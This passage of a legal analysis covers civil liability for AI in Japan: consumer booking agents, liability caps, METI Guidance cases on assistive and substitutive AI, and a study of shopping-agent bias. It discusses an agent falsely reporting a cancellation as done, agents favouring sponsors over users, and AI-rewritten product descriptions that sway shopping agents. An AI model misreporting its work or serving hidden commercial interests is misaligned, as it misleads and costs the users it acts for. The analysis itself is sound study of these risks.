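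The provider's description of the service also matters. TOKIUM (2025), which sells expense-management software, defines its AI agent in the terms of use as a service that assists in achieving what users ask for, using resources that include other companies' AI. That wording suggests a duty of care rather than a guaranteed result. Companies can be bolder when presenting their services. LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE and Yahoo! Japan, has a consumer agent called Agent i. *LINEヤフーの提供するAI Agentの概要と方針* (葭沢, 2026) lists among the agent's intended strengths managing and carrying out complex tasks, from bookings and purchases to follow-up. A user who hears this will expect a cancellation to go through. If a company advertised an agent this way but wrote "assists" in its terms, a court would have to decide which description was the promise. The advertising ought to carry considerable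 weight, since few consumers read the terms.

METI's only worked example of an agent gives some idea of how much care a court might expect. A company that sells online courses lets an agent answer customers' questions. The agent tells a customer that a course qualifies for a public subsidy, relying on general information from the internet and overlooking the company's own record that the course did not qualify. METI considers a stricter duty of care likely when a business gives consumers explanations that affect their important interests. It suggests that the company may have to pass such questions to a person if the AI cannot answer them accurately enough, and that a clear advance warning about possible wrong answers counts in the company's favour. The example concerns tort law and wrong information, but the reasoning applies fairly well to booking agents. A booking provider could reasonably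 have to make its agent wait for the hotel's confirmation number. A general warning about errors should help the provider less once the agent has reported a particular cancellation as done.

The provider would still have a valid excuse if the hotel's system was down or the user entered the wrong booking number. An error in an AI model that the provider licensed from a developer is a weaker excuse, because the provider chose the model and built its service on it.

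### Terms that limit liability

Providers can try to limit their liability through their terms of use, but Article 8 of the Consumer Contract Act restricts this when the user is a consumer, meaning an individual not acting for business. According to the government's English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Consumer Contract Act*, 2000), a clause is void if it excludes all of a company's liability for breach or lets the company decide whether it is liable. A clause that caps liability is void where the company acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The company may cap its liability for ordinary negligence, but since a 2022 amendment the clause must make clear that it covers only ordinary negligence, so a clause limiting liability "to the extent permitted by law" has no effect.

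A common limit on liability is the amount the customer has paid. FirstServer, a Japanese hosting company that lost many customers' data in 2012, had such a clause. *Disclaimer Provisions in Terms of Use Save Companies*, a law firm's article on storialaw.jp, explains that this limit would be void towards consumers in cases of intent or gross negligence. Under the 2022 amendment, the wording quoted in the article would probably be void for ordinary negligence too, because it does not distinguish ordinary from gross negligence. Even a void clause can save a company money if it discourages complaints. The firm suspects that companies find such clauses convenient for this reason, since many users give up when they read them.

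Suppose a user has booked a room for ¥40,000. The hotel allows free cancellation until a week before the stay and charges the full price to guests who don't show up. Ten days before the stay, the user tells the agent to cancel, and the app displays "cancelled", but the hotel never receives the cancellation and charges the user ¥40,000. The user has paid the provider ¥6,000 in subscription fees so far. The table covers the case in which the provider has breached its contract.

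| Provider's terms | Provider's fault | User recovers | User bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Ordinary negligence | ¥40,000 | ¥0 |
| All liability excluded | Ordinary negligence | ¥40,000 | ¥0 |
| Limited to fees paid, expressly for ordinary negligence only | Ordinary negligence | ¥6,000 | ¥34,000 |
| Limited to fees paid, expressly for ordinary negligence only | Gross negligence | ¥40,000 | ¥0 |
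| Limited to fees paid "to the extent permitted by law" | Ordinary negligence | ¥40,000 | ¥0 |

If the user had given the instruction the day before the stay, when the hotel would have charged half the price anyway, the agent's failure would have cost only ¥20,000. A court can also reduce the damages if the user was careless, for instance by ignoring an email from the hotel confirming that it was expecting them. Article 9 of the Act also voids any part of a cancellation fee that exceeds the average loss such cancellations cause the business. If a missing guest costs the hotel ¥32,000 on average, because it saves on breakfast and cleaning, the user owes ¥32,000, and the claim against the provider falls accordingly.

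If the agent is free, a limit equal to the fees paid is zero, which amounts to excluding all liability and is probably void. Oddly, the user of a free agent could then recover ¥40,000, while a subscriber recovers ¥6,000. A provider could try to avoid this by setting a small fixed limit, such as ¥1,000. A consumer might challenge that limit under Article 10, which voids clauses that depart from the ordinary rules and harm consumers' interests one-sidedly and in bad faith, but the outcome would be uncertain.

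For paying users, much depends on whether the provider's negligence was ordinary or gross. One unexplained failure is unlikely to be gross negligence. A provider that knew for weeks that cancellations at a certain hotel chain were failing, and left the function running, would be much more likely to be found grossly negligent. A well-drafted limit on the provider's liability will therefore be valid against most users harmed by a single error.

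Article 8 also does not help when a provider promises little. It voids clauses that exclude liability for a breach, but a provider that only undertook to assist may not have breached the contract. A consumer who relied on exaggerated advertising has another remedy under Article 4, which allows consumers to rescind a contract if the company told them something untrue about an important matter, such as the quality of the service. Rescission would recover the ¥6,000 in fees, but not the hotel's ¥40,000.

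### Who can better bear the loss

Providers have good reasons to want a limit. A subscription costing a few hundred yen a month can lead to a claim for a luxury hotel or an intercontinental flight. Software errors also tend to occur all at once. If a faulty update made 5,000 cancellations fail on one holiday weekend, at ¥40,000 each, the provider would owe ¥200 million. It may be unable to recover this from the developer, because the Consumer Contract Act doesn't cover contracts between companies and the developer may have limited its own liability. METI also records the view that the lack of court decisions and of an agreed reading of the law has discouraged companies from developing and adopting AI.

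The consumer's case is that the provider can do more about errors than the user can. A user cannot inspect the agent or negotiate the terms, and checking every cancellation by telephone would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The provider can test its service, fix it and spread the remaining cost. If one cancellation in 1,000 failed and each failure cost ¥40,000, full compensation would add an average of ¥40 per cancellation. That is a small price for a service people want to rely on, although the provider would need insurance or reserves for a weekend when many cancellations fail. A liability limit based on the value of the bookings an agent may handle, say ¥100,000 each, would fit the risk much better than one based on subscription fees. It would cover most hotel guests in full and still protect the provider from a single very large claim.

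Few people will sue over a sum as small as ¥34,000, so the Consumer Contract Act lets certified consumer organisations demand that a company stop using void clauses, even if no victim has gone to court. This removes the clause for future customers but compensates nobody. A separate 2013 act allows collective claims for consumers' financial losses, which might suit a fault that affected thousands of bookings in the same way. Someone would first have to notice the pattern, though. On 29 October 2026, Joji Shishido, the Panel's chair, and Kyoko Ishida, a professor at Waseda University, proposed to the Consumer Commission's expert panel that consumer organisations use AI to analyse complaints and alert the authorities, 日本時事新聞 reported.

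### An agent that works for someone else

The hotel guest receives a bill and so knows that something went wrong. Suppose instead that the agent books a room for ¥18,000 because the hotel pays the provider a commission, although an equally good room next door costs ¥15,000. The user is happy with the room and never learns about the other one. If the contract resembles a mandate, the user can argue that the provider breached its duty of care by putting its own income first. But a user who doesn't know about the ¥3,000 loss won't claim for it, and a sentence in the terms about sponsored results may make it doubtful that there was a breach at all.

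Akira Tokutsu, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, raised this conflict before the Consumer Commission's panel on 5 November 2026. He expects that large technology companies may provide many consumer agents. These companies have advertisers to satisfy, so the agents' output may favour the provider or its sponsors. According to the account of his slides in 日本時事新聞, he once asked a generative AI for the best caffeine-free tea to give as a present, and the answer left him wondering whether it was really just a hallucination, a plausible falsehood produced by AI. One odd answer is not evidence of hidden advertising, but it illustrates the user's position, because an innocent error and a paid recommendation can look exactly the same.

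The large Japanese providers have this mixture of interests. LY Corporation offers Agent i, but it also sells advertising and runs an online shopping service. Rakuten owns one of the country's biggest online marketplaces. Saito and Hirate (2025) reported in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* that the group already offered a general-purpose AI agent widely and planned to use such technology across the shopping experience. What both companies earn depends partly on where people shop, though this doesn't prove that their agents favour anyone.

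Tokutsu thought the quality of agents would matter less than whether consumers judged it correctly. People who know an agent is bad will not use it, so the harm comes from bad agents that people trust. He feared, from his own experience, that things were already moving that way.

#### How shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested how easily shopping agents' choices shift for reasons unrelated to the buyer. They built an imitation online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon, in eight categories including toothpaste and washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". An agent then looked at the page and bought one item for a person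 with no particular requirements. Because the changes were random, the researchers could work out how much each one affected the choice.

All three main models chose products in the top row more often. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 was also much more likely to choose from the left-hand column, so by the study's estimates it would pick the top-left of eight identical products about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when the agent received a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page.

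The newest models in the study almost never broke an explicit instruction, such as a budget. This suggests that the overspending in the Panel's earphone example should be rare, and smaller errors within the budget more common. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both made mistakes that a buyer would hardly notice. When choosing among otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose one rated 0.1 points higher in 28.7% of trials.

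The agents were less likely to choose products marked "Sponsored", which gives sellers a reason to seek influence that carries no label. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, without changing the product itself. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the trials, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

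Nobody had paid these agents to favour a seller, so the study measures how easily they can be swayed, not how often providers abuse this. The imitation shop had no detailed product pages, and companies have since replaced the models, so the exact numbers will be out of date. Even an update to the same model can change the results. When Google moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview to its official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A test before launch would therefore not be enough for a service whose model changes every few months.

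#### Measures that do not wait for a complaint

Tokutsu set out two responses to agents that consumers cannot judge. Optimists expect good AI to read long contracts and see through manipulative web pages on the consumer's behalf. Others want new consumer law for agents, including a ban on designs that distort an AI's judgment and requirements for the agents themselves, comparable to product safety law. Tokutsu doubted that competition, courts or regulators could solve the problem alone, since the systems are opaque and the subject is highly technical. He wanted public and private bodies to cooperate in both writing and enforcing rules, and asked how anyone would establish that an AI was biased.

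Experiments like the one with the imitation shop are part of the answer, because a tester can swap two products and see whether the agent's choice changes without understanding how the model works inside. To detect commercial bias, the tester would also have to know which sellers pay the provider, and compare how often the agent recommends them with how often it recommends equally good competitors. Only the provider has the list of payments, so the law would probably have to require the provider to disclose it, at least to the tester.

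The Consumer Commission's panel has moved towards preventive measures. Its secretariat presented a draft outline of the final report on 26 November 2026, two days after the panel on liability first met. The draft focuses on how AI affects consumers' decisions, 日本時事新聞 reported. These effects accumulate, are hard for consumers to notice or guard against, and are difficult to compensate for afterwards. The draft therefore favours safeguards that work even if nobody recognises the harm. It also acknowledges that researchers are still establishing how far AI use causes these effects and how large the risk is.

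The draft divides the work among government, independent research and testing bodies, businesses, and organisations that support consumers. Testing bodies would help detect undue influence, and businesses would build consumer protection into their services from the design stage. A planned section of the last chapter would cover the limits and possibilities of existing civil law. The secretariat has so far written only headings and short summaries, so it is not clear what a provider would have to do. Emiko Maruyama, the panel's deputy chair, also sits on the Panel on liability, which should make it easier to fit the two sets of proposals together.

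The draft points to Article 16 of the AI Act, under which the government analyses cases where AI has infringed people's rights and can then give businesses guidance and advice. Officials could use that power to approach a provider whose agent kept choosing the ¥18,000 room, even if no guest had complained, but they could not make the provider repay the ¥3,000.

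## Harm to others when a person makes the final decision

The non-binding METI Guidance begins its discussion of third parties' tort claims with cases in which a person makes the final decision. For example, a lawyer reads an AI's research before advising a client, or a marketing employee picks one of an AI's pictures for an advertisement. Both use assistive AI, and METI believes that most AI today is of this kind.

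There are three reasons for treating an AI as assistive. The AI may not really be doing the person's job, as when it plans a delivery route but cannot see the road. A law may reserve the final judgment for a person, as the Attorney Act does for much legal work. Or the output may infringe somebody's rights, so a person needs to assess it before using it. METI puts image generators and tenant-screening systems in the assistive category for this last reason.

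### The user's duty of care

Users of assistive AI must take the care that a reasonable person in their occupation or position would take. Using AI neither raises nor lowers this standard. A court considers how great the risk was and how serious the harm could be, as it would in a case without AI.

In METI's simplest example, a route planner sends a large truck down a bad, narrow road. The driver hesitates but follows the route, because the schedule is tight and late deliveries bring penalties. The truck runs off the road and a customer's goods are damaged. The driver was probably negligent, since the danger of a narrow road is easy to see and the truck could have turned back. The haulage company then also has to pay under Article 715 of the Civil Code, which makes employers liable for their employees' torts at work. If managers had told drivers always to follow the AI, the managers might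 be at fault too. Arguably, the same applies to managers who set a schedule that leaves no time to turn back, although METI does not say so.

In another example, a lawyer asks an AI to analyse a client's dispute. The AI cites several precedents that do not exist, and most of the real ones do not support the client. The AI's conclusion matches the lawyer's own view, so the lawyer does no further research, rules out a settlement and loses the case. Any competent lawyer would have confirmed that the precedents existed, and METI thinks this lawyer would be unlikely to escape liability. The client has a contract with the lawyer, but the standard of care is practically the same in contract and tort.

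This rule has an advantage for victims. The truck company's customer can show that the driver was careless without learning how the AI chose the route. The evidence concerns a road and a driver, and courts have long dealt with evidence of that kind.

### The navigation system and the scratched car

Companies that develop or provide assistive AI are seldom liable to third parties. Tort law traditionally does not normally treat a supplier's act as the legal cause of harm if another person's decision came between the act and the harm. METI illustrates this with a Fukushima District Court judgment of 4 December 2018 about a car navigation system.

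A driver had followed the system's directions onto a narrow road, where overgrown trees scratched the car. The driver sued the manufacturers in tort and under product liability. The court rejected both claims for four reasons:

- A navigation system cannot provide accurate, up-to-the-minute information about the condition of every road in the country, or could do so only with extreme difficulty.
- The driver, who is actually on the road, is best able to judge whether it is safe.
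- The screen and the manual both warned drivers to follow actual road conditions.
- The official topographic map showed the road as one for light vehicles, so the system had not chosen a road that was closed to cars.

The court concluded that the driver should have relied on their own judgment and that the directions did not legally cause the scratches.

The second reason matters most for AI. It applies well to the truck driver, who could see the narrow road, and to the lawyer, who could look up a precedent, but not to users who can see an AI's output and have no practical way of seeing what is wrong with it. The ruling is also a modest precedent, since it came from a district court and concerned scratched paint, while AI could do much greater harm.

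METI therefore attaches two conditions to the supplier's protection. One is that the supplier must explain what the AI can and cannot do, how to use it, and any important risks the supplier could reasonably foresee. The amount of explanation required depends on the danger, how much more the supplier knows than the user, and who the user is. Suppliers of ordinary equipment have a similar duty. In 2002 the Tokyo High Court held a manufacturer liable for not properly explaining a blood pump used in a heart-lung machine.

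The other condition is a duty to design the AI with suitable safeguards. This duty normally arises only if users cannot easily foresee the particular risk or control the output. The route planner's supplier had told the haulage company that drivers must check the road themselves, which drivers can do. The supplier therefore probably had no further duty, but an image generator is a harder case.

### A picture that resembles a celebrity

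In Japan, famous people have a right of publicity, which is the exclusive right to profit from the power of their name and image to attract customers. The Supreme Court held in 2012, in a dispute over magazine photographs of a singer, that using a person's image without permission infringes this right if the dominant purpose is to exploit the image's appeal to customers. The court's examples were selling the image as a product in itself, putting it on goods to make them stand out, and using it to advertise goods.

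METI imagines an apparel company employee who makes web advertisements with a general-purpose image generator. The employee enters no names, tries out a wide range of people and poses, and chooses pictures that suit the brand. The employee does not notice that the picture in the main advertisement closely resembles a celebrity known all over Japan.

The company cannot defend itself by saying that it used no photograph of the celebrity. In a 2005 case about a rock singer and a figure on pachinko machines, the Tokyo District Court considered whether people who knew the singer would easily recognise him in the figure. The singer lost because they would not have, but people who know the celebrity would easily recognise them in the advertisement's picture.

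The employee's ignorance is a better argument, because it seems odd to say that someone's dominant purpose was to exploit a celebrity they had not recognised. METI acknowledges this view but expects courts to look at outward facts, as they have in earlier cases. The celebrity is famous, the likeness is close and the company used the picture to sell clothes, so a court would probably find that the company infringed the right.

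The celebrity must also prove negligence to get damages. A company that publishes advertisements should make reasonable checks, and here a simple check would have revealed the likeness. The company would probably have to pay, but the supplier probably would not, because Japanese courts have generally held people liable for assisting a tort only when the tort was intentional.

The result may be different if the picture resembles a television presenter known in only one region. A court might decide that the company was not exploiting the presenter's fame, or that it could not have foreseen the problem even with reasonable care. The company could support this defence with records showing that it kept celebrities' names out of its prompts and had confirmed that the generator was unlikely to depict real people. The presenter would then receive no damages from either company, a small example of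 the vacuum of responsibility that the Panel wants to avoid. If the advertisement infringed the presenter's right, a court might still order the company to withdraw it, because an injunction does not usually require negligence.

### The supplier's duty and the karaoke case

If the employee recognises the celebrity and uses the picture because it will sell more clothes, this is an intentional tort, and the apparel company has to pay damages. The supplier may also be liable for having made the tort easier, because Article 719 of the Civil Code makes a person who assists a tort jointly liable with the person who commits it.

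The closest precedent is the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment on the duty of care of a rental business operator* (2001). In 1991 a company in Ibaraki Prefecture rented karaoke machines to a man who ran two restaurants with partners. The company told him, in the rental document and through its staff, that he needed a licence from the society that managed the copyright in most karaoke songs. It delivered the machines without checking whether he had a licence or had applied for one. The restaurants played the songs without a licence for years. In June 1995 the company learned that the society had obtained a provisional court order against him. He promised to settle the matter, and in September the company rented him new machines.

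The High Court held that the warning was enough for the first period, because nothing had given the company reason to suspect the customer. It found negligence only from September 1995. The Supreme Court of Japan disagreed and held the company liable for both periods, because it should have confirmed before delivering the machines that the customer had a licence or had applied for one. The company had to pay ¥7,539,239, based on a licence fee of ¥73,542 a month for each restaurant.

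The court relied on five considerations together. Most karaoke songs are under copyright, so using the machines without a licence was likely to infringe it. Copyright infringement is a crime. The rental company made money from the machines. The company should have foreseen the infringement, because it was common knowledge that restaurants often failed to get licences. It could also have easily checked whether a restaurant had one.

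METI thinks suppliers of image generators have a lighter duty because people use these tools lawfully for many purposes, which makes infringement less likely and harder for the supplier to foresee. Infringing the right of publicity is also not a crime. The supplier therefore does not have to vet its customers, but it may have to warn them and design some precautions into the tool.

For image generators, this is close to the High Court's approach to karaoke, under which a warning was enough until there were grounds for suspicion. The Supreme Court rejected that approach because the facts about karaoke were so clear. If advertisers were widely known to be using a particular generator to copy celebrities, its supplier's position would begin to resemble the rental company's.

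#### Precautions in the design

An image generator can reproduce a real face if it has memorised pictures instead of learning what faces have in common, which developers call overfitting. They can make it less likely by training the model on a very large collection of images. They can also replace names in the captions with longer, more general descriptions, so that the model does not connect a face with a name, or train the model on compressed versions of the pictures that keep only the important features. Once the generator is in use, a filter can remove celebrities' names from prompts.

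If the collection is small, the developer may need to add regularisation. A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce a score called the loss, which normally measures its errors. With regularisation, the developer adds a penalty for complexity:

Loss = prediction error + λ × complexity

A model that memorises individual pictures tends to be more complex, so it gets a worse score. The developer chooses λ. A higher value discourages memorising more strongly but may make the pictures worse.

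METI does not expect every supplier to take all these precautions, as long as the overall risk is reasonably low. In its example, the developer used about a billion images, rewrote the captions and trained the model on compressed versions. Nobody had reported another picture resembling this celebrity. The supplier would therefore not be liable, even though its customer acted on purpose.

The supplier would be more likely to be liable if certain prompts, such as a celebrity's name or main features, reliably produced a close likeness. It would then be wrong to leave prevention entirely to users, who cannot compare every picture with every famous face. Negligence would also be easier to prove if the celebrity complained and the supplier changed nothing. The lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026), in *METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”*, add that liability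 becomes more likely if the same problem keeps recurring in a service with many users. A supplier that was not liable for the first picture might therefore become liable for later ones.

Shirane and Yasuda also point out that the Guidance does not cover open-source AI, or cases where the developer and the provider are different companies. Both gaps matter for image generators. A developer may release a model with a name filter, and a provider may build a service on it without the filter. The provider is then the obvious defendant, but a celebrity may find it hard to prove which of the two should have blocked the likeness.

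#### A generator sold for its likenesses

In the last version, the developer trains a generator on celebrities' pictures labelled with their names. The generator often produces the same or similar faces when users enter those names, and the developer advertises this as the reason to buy it. The developer may infringe the right of publicity directly, whatever its customers do with the pictures, because selling such a generator is much like selling the celebrities' pictures, and their fame distinguishes the product from its competitors.

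METI also records the opposing view that the developer sells only software and the users generate the pictures. That argument is reasonable for a general-purpose image generator, but much less convincing for a product whose main attraction is making pictures of famous people.

### A tenant screening system with a hidden bias

A landlord who receives a credit score for a rental applicant cannot tell from the number whether the AI has treated the applicant unfairly. METI gives the example of a nationwide landlord whose screening system puts more weight on income and type of employment than is needed to judge tenants, and as a result treats women much less favourably than men. The developer knows about the bias but has neither corrected nor disclosed it. One of the landlord's employees vaguely senses that rejections of women have risen unnaturally, but still relies on the system to reject a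 woman's application.

Landlords are generally free to choose their tenants, so a court would first have to find that the refusal was socially unacceptable. If it was, the landlord and the developer may both be liable. The landlord's duty is mainly to find out whether the whole system is fair, because studying one score would reveal little. It could ask the developer what percentage of suitable applicants of each sex the AI approves. If the AI approves 80% of suitable men but only 60% of suitable women, the landlord has a clear warning. The developer should have reduced the bias or told the landlord about it.

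The companies are less likely to be liable if the bias develops later and they were monitoring for it. In a second version of the case, a community with shared political beliefs about work settles in one area, and its members often change jobs. The AI learns to treat living there as a risk and rejects many of their applications. Neither company could have foreseen this when the landlord adopted the system. A company could be negligent once it could have recognised the pattern, which may happen sooner for the developer because it knows more about testing for bias. Applicants rejected before then may receive no compensation.

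### Voluntary guidelines as evidence of care

The AI Guidelines for Business can give the companies in these examples an idea of what reasonable care involves. The government first published these voluntary guidelines in 2024 and last revised them in March 2026. They advise companies to analyse the risks of their AI, set up a system to manage those risks and keep improving it as problems emerge. For tenant screening, they recommend that the user collect information about bias and involve a person in decisions, and that the provider monitor the results.

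Following the guidelines can help a company defend itself on both parts of the negligence test. If it analysed the risks properly and something unusual still went wrong, its analysis is evidence that it could not have foreseen the harm. If it took sensible measures against the risks it did foresee, a court is less likely to find that it should have done more. A user can also strengthen its defence somewhat by checking whether the supplier is certified under an international AI management standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and whether the AI suits the intended work.

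METI says that neither following the guidelines nor ignoring them settles whether a company was negligent. The guidelines do not cover every situation, and no company has to do everything in them. A landlord with an impressive risk policy would still risk being found negligent if its staff had noticed the rise in rejections and done nothing. However, METI thinks that a developer who does no monitoring at all may be negligent if a bias develops, so a court could treat monitoring almost as a duty even though the guidelines make it voluntary.

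### How well people can check an AI

The rule for assistive AI depends on people noticing the AI's mistakes, which becomes less realistic as the AI improves. METI records an opinion from its study group that people may pay less attention when working with advanced AI, so courts should perhaps not be too quick to blame a professional who misses an error. The opinion refers to findings in cognitive science but gives no figures for how often people miss mistakes. It is a good reason to test the rule, but it doesn't show how the rule should change.

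A more accurate AI can make clients much safer even if the lawyer becomes a worse checker. Suppose a lawyer checks 50 citations from an AI every working day, or about 1,000 a month. If one in ten is false, the lawyer finds several every day and has good reason to stay alert. If the lawyer misses 5% of the false ones, five a month get through. Now suppose a better AI gets only one citation in 1,000 wrong. Even if the lawyer has grown careless and misses half of these errors, only one gets through every two months. But a client harmed by that error can still correctly say that a careful lawyer would have looked up the case.

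For citations, that client should probably win. Looking up a precedent takes little time, and a lawyer can do it every time, however good the AI is. The study group's doubt is more justified where checking means making the whole judgment again. A doctor who reviews an AI's reading of a scan has no list of real tumours to compare it with. If the AI is usually right, the doctor may reasonably hesitate to overrule it, and a court that knows the outcome may underestimate how difficult that decision was.

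The current rule also gives suppliers a reason to present their products as assistive. An AI counts as substitutive only if the supplier offers it as a replacement for human judgment, and suppliers of substitutive AI must meet a higher standard. A supplier could therefore tell users to check everything, even if it knows that hardly anyone will. The duty to design safely partly addresses this problem, because it depends on what users can really foresee and control. If a supplier's own records showed that users accepted almost every output within a second, a court could reasonably decide that a warning was not enough.

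The study group also heard a suggestion that professionals' duty of care could include deciding how to use AI in their field, as well as judging its individual answers. A law firm might then have to decide which tasks to give the AI, require a separate search for every precedent, and occasionally test whether its lawyers catch false ones. A client could sue the firm for failing to take these steps, even if the lawyer who missed the error had been at least as attentive as most people would be.

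## Harm to others when no person checks the decision

Some companies let an AI inspect goods by X-ray, and human inspectors never see most of the images. If the AI passes a handbag with a blade inside and the blade cuts the buyer, negligence is hard to apply. A court normally compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done, but in this case no person decided that the bag was safe.

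METI calls this kind of AI "dependable/substitutive". "Dependable" is a slightly misleading translation of 依拠, which means reliance, so the term describes how people use the AI, not how reliable it is. METI found no Japanese judgment that directly covers negligence by the user of such an AI, so it looked to disputes about cash machines, which have long paid out money without a clerk's decision.

### The cash machine judgments

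A bank that pays a depositor's money to a thief may still owe the depositor that money. Under Article 478 of the Civil Code, it does not if the thief appeared to be entitled to the money and the bank acted in good faith and without negligence. When a clerk hands over the cash, a court can ask whether the clerk should have noticed something odd, but a cash machine checks only a card and a number.

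On 19 July 1993, the Supreme Court ruled on a withdrawal by an unauthorised person who had used a genuine card and the correct PIN. The bank's terms excluded its liability for such withdrawals. The court held that the exclusion applied unless there were special circumstances on the bank's side, such as poor management of PINs. Cards then stored the PIN in coded form on the magnetic strip, and anyone could buy a reader to help decode it. The court still considered the system secure enough, because decoding a PIN took a fair amount of computing knowledge and skill.

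On 8 April 2003, the court ruled that a bank is free of negligence only if it took care, in installing and managing the whole system, to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible. This includes telling depositors clearly that withdrawals by machine are possible. Depositors who don't know this have less reason to guard their passbook and PIN.

Since these judgments, courts have asked whether the bank set up and ran its machines carefully, rather than what it should have noticed at the moment of the theft. The Tokyo High Court took the same approach to internet banking in 2006. METI proposes it for substitutive AI, which also completes each task without a final human decision. The judgments were about whether a bank still owed its customer money, not about tort, but METI considers their reasoning on negligence useful in tort cases too.

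The METI Guidance came out of four meetings of a study group of legal and technical experts. METI published minutes that leave most opinions unattributed. According to the minutes of the last meeting, on 14 January 2026, one member objected to a draft that seemed to derive the rule for AI directly from the cash machine cases. The member wanted the text to show only what would follow if a court extended those judgments. A court could therefore accept the Supreme Court's judgments about banks and still reject METI's conclusion about AI.

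### When a user may rely on the AI

METI allows this treatment only when there is a need to leave the decision to the AI and the AI is accurate and safe enough to make that reasonable. The supplier must also have provided the AI as a replacement for human judgment.

There is a need to let the AI decide without a human check if it brings benefits that would be hard to achieve with a person involved in each decision. There may be too much work for people to handle, or the work may have to happen at a time or place where people can hardly do it. If people could check the output without losing the benefit, they may have a duty to check it. One member of the study group doubted whether a large gain in efficiency should be enough on its own. The doubt is fair, since almost any company can show that removing people saves time.

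METI judges the AI's accuracy and safety by comparing it with a reasonable person who does the same kind of work. Courts already judge human carelessness this way, so the AI is held to no higher standard than the worker it replaces. Compliance with regulations or industry safety standards helps to show that an AI is accurate and safe enough, as does widespread use. A company can also look at the developer's test results and the AI's known errors, find out how the test conditions differed from its own, and run further tests in its workplace.

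The AI need not be better than people at everything. People or another system can take over in conditions where it does badly, and METI judges the process as a whole. When human and machine accuracy are difficult to compare, a court may also weigh the AI's benefits against its risks, unless the AI could seriously harm someone's life or health.

The standard may rise as more accurate systems become common. A court may then compare an AI with those systems instead of with a person, and a company that keeps an inferior one may be negligent. Refusing to rely on a good AI could eventually be careless too. In METI's *第2回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the October 2025 meeting, a member mentioned a case abroad in which a doctor rejected an AI's correct diagnosis, the patient was treated too late, and a lawsuit followed.

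### The duties to build and run the process

The user of a substitutive AI has a duty to build a sound work process around it. This means choosing a task suited to automation, choosing an AI good enough for that task, and deciding where people should still be involved. The user must then keep the risks of running the process as low as reasonably possible. An AI's accuracy can change after an update or further training, so the user should check that it is still fit to work without a person's approval. METI suggests the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business as a source of suitable measures.

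A user who has done all this has no further duty to find and correct every wrong output. Several members of the study group insisted that this makes the user's burden different rather than lighter, and the group's chair, Otsuka, agreed in his summing-up of the October meeting. An inspection firm now has to justify its choice of AI, its staffing and its monitoring instead of showing that someone looked carefully at a particular bag, which may take much more evidence.

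Developers and providers must meet a higher standard of design and explanation than with assistive AI, because no person checks for errors before they cause harm. They should make the AI as accurate as reasonably feasible and consider safeguards for the errors that remain. They should also tell the user which conditions increase the risk and where a person should step in.

### A blade in a handbag

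METI's main example is a firm that inspects every bag a manufacturer makes. The firm combines an X-ray machine with an image-recognition AI from another company. Under specific conditions, the AI finds about 98% of foreign objects of 1 mm or larger. A person reviews the images for which the AI's result is uncertain. The service is more accurate than inspection by people alone and takes about half the time.

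For three years, there are only a few complaints, about scraps of paper or fabric. In the fourth year, the AI passes a bag containing a 2 cm cutter blade, which injures the consumer who bought the bag. The AI can normally detect such objects, but this blade is behind a component of the bag. METI describes the chance of such a miss as extremely low.

The manufacturer sold a bag with a manufacturing defect, so it is liable to the consumer under the Product Liability Act even if it was not negligent. The inspection firm may also be liable, to the manufacturer for breach of contract or to the consumer in tort. METI applies the same standard of care to both claims. The contract does little to define that standard, because it requires only "commercially reasonable care and skill".

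A Tokyo District Court judgment of 14 March 2014 gives a better idea of the standard. A customer had asked a company to X-ray bags and other goods for metal, under an oral agreement that did not specify how accurate the inspection had to be. An employee watched the screen. The court held that the company had to be as accurate as a person of average attentiveness, who would typically find most of the objects that this kind of work can detect. It also held that the company had not promised to find every object.

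METI considers an AI with a very high detection rate better than that. The AI can also inspect large numbers of bags quickly, so it very likely qualifies as substitutive. The firm's liability then depends on whether it sent the right images to people, used experienced reviewers, checked the AI for deterioration and used past mistakes to improve it. If the firm did these things properly, it would not be negligent merely because the AI missed this blade.

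The developer is unlikely to be liable to the consumer if the AI was as good as a reasonable inspector and as accurate as the inspection firm's order required. Whether the order should matter to the consumer is debatable, since the consumer never saw it. METI thinks it should because the developer built the AI for the firm's particular purpose, and no AI can detect everything.

The position of the blade could still matter. METI's list of suitable measures for the developer includes finding out which sizes, positions and materials the AI has trouble detecting. If the developer knew that the AI often missed objects behind buckles and did not tell the firm, the firm would have had no reason to send those images to a person, and the developer would probably have breached its duty to explain. If the developer did tell the firm and the firm changed nothing, the firm would be at fault instead.

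If neither the firm nor the developer was at fault, the manufacturer bears the loss, even though it hired the firm, a competent one, to prevent such an accident. The consumer still gets compensation. But METI's reasoning about the firm and the developer does not depend on the manufacturer being able to pay, so if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt, the consumer could receive nothing.

### An illustration of the error rates

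The following figures are invented, except for the AI's detection rate of 98%, which comes from METI's example. Suppose a factory makes a million bags and 1,000 of them contain a blade. Human inspectors find 95% of the blades. In the combined process, people check 50,000 bags that the AI would otherwise have passed with low confidence. These bags contain 15 of the 20 blades that the AI would have missed, and people find 12 of the 15. The table leaves out false alarms, which cost money but don't injure anyone.

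| Method | Bags people look at | Blades found | Blades missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People alone | 1,000,000 | 950 | 50 |
| AI alone | 0 | 980 | 20 |
| AI, with people checking doubtful bags | 50,000 | 992 | 8 |

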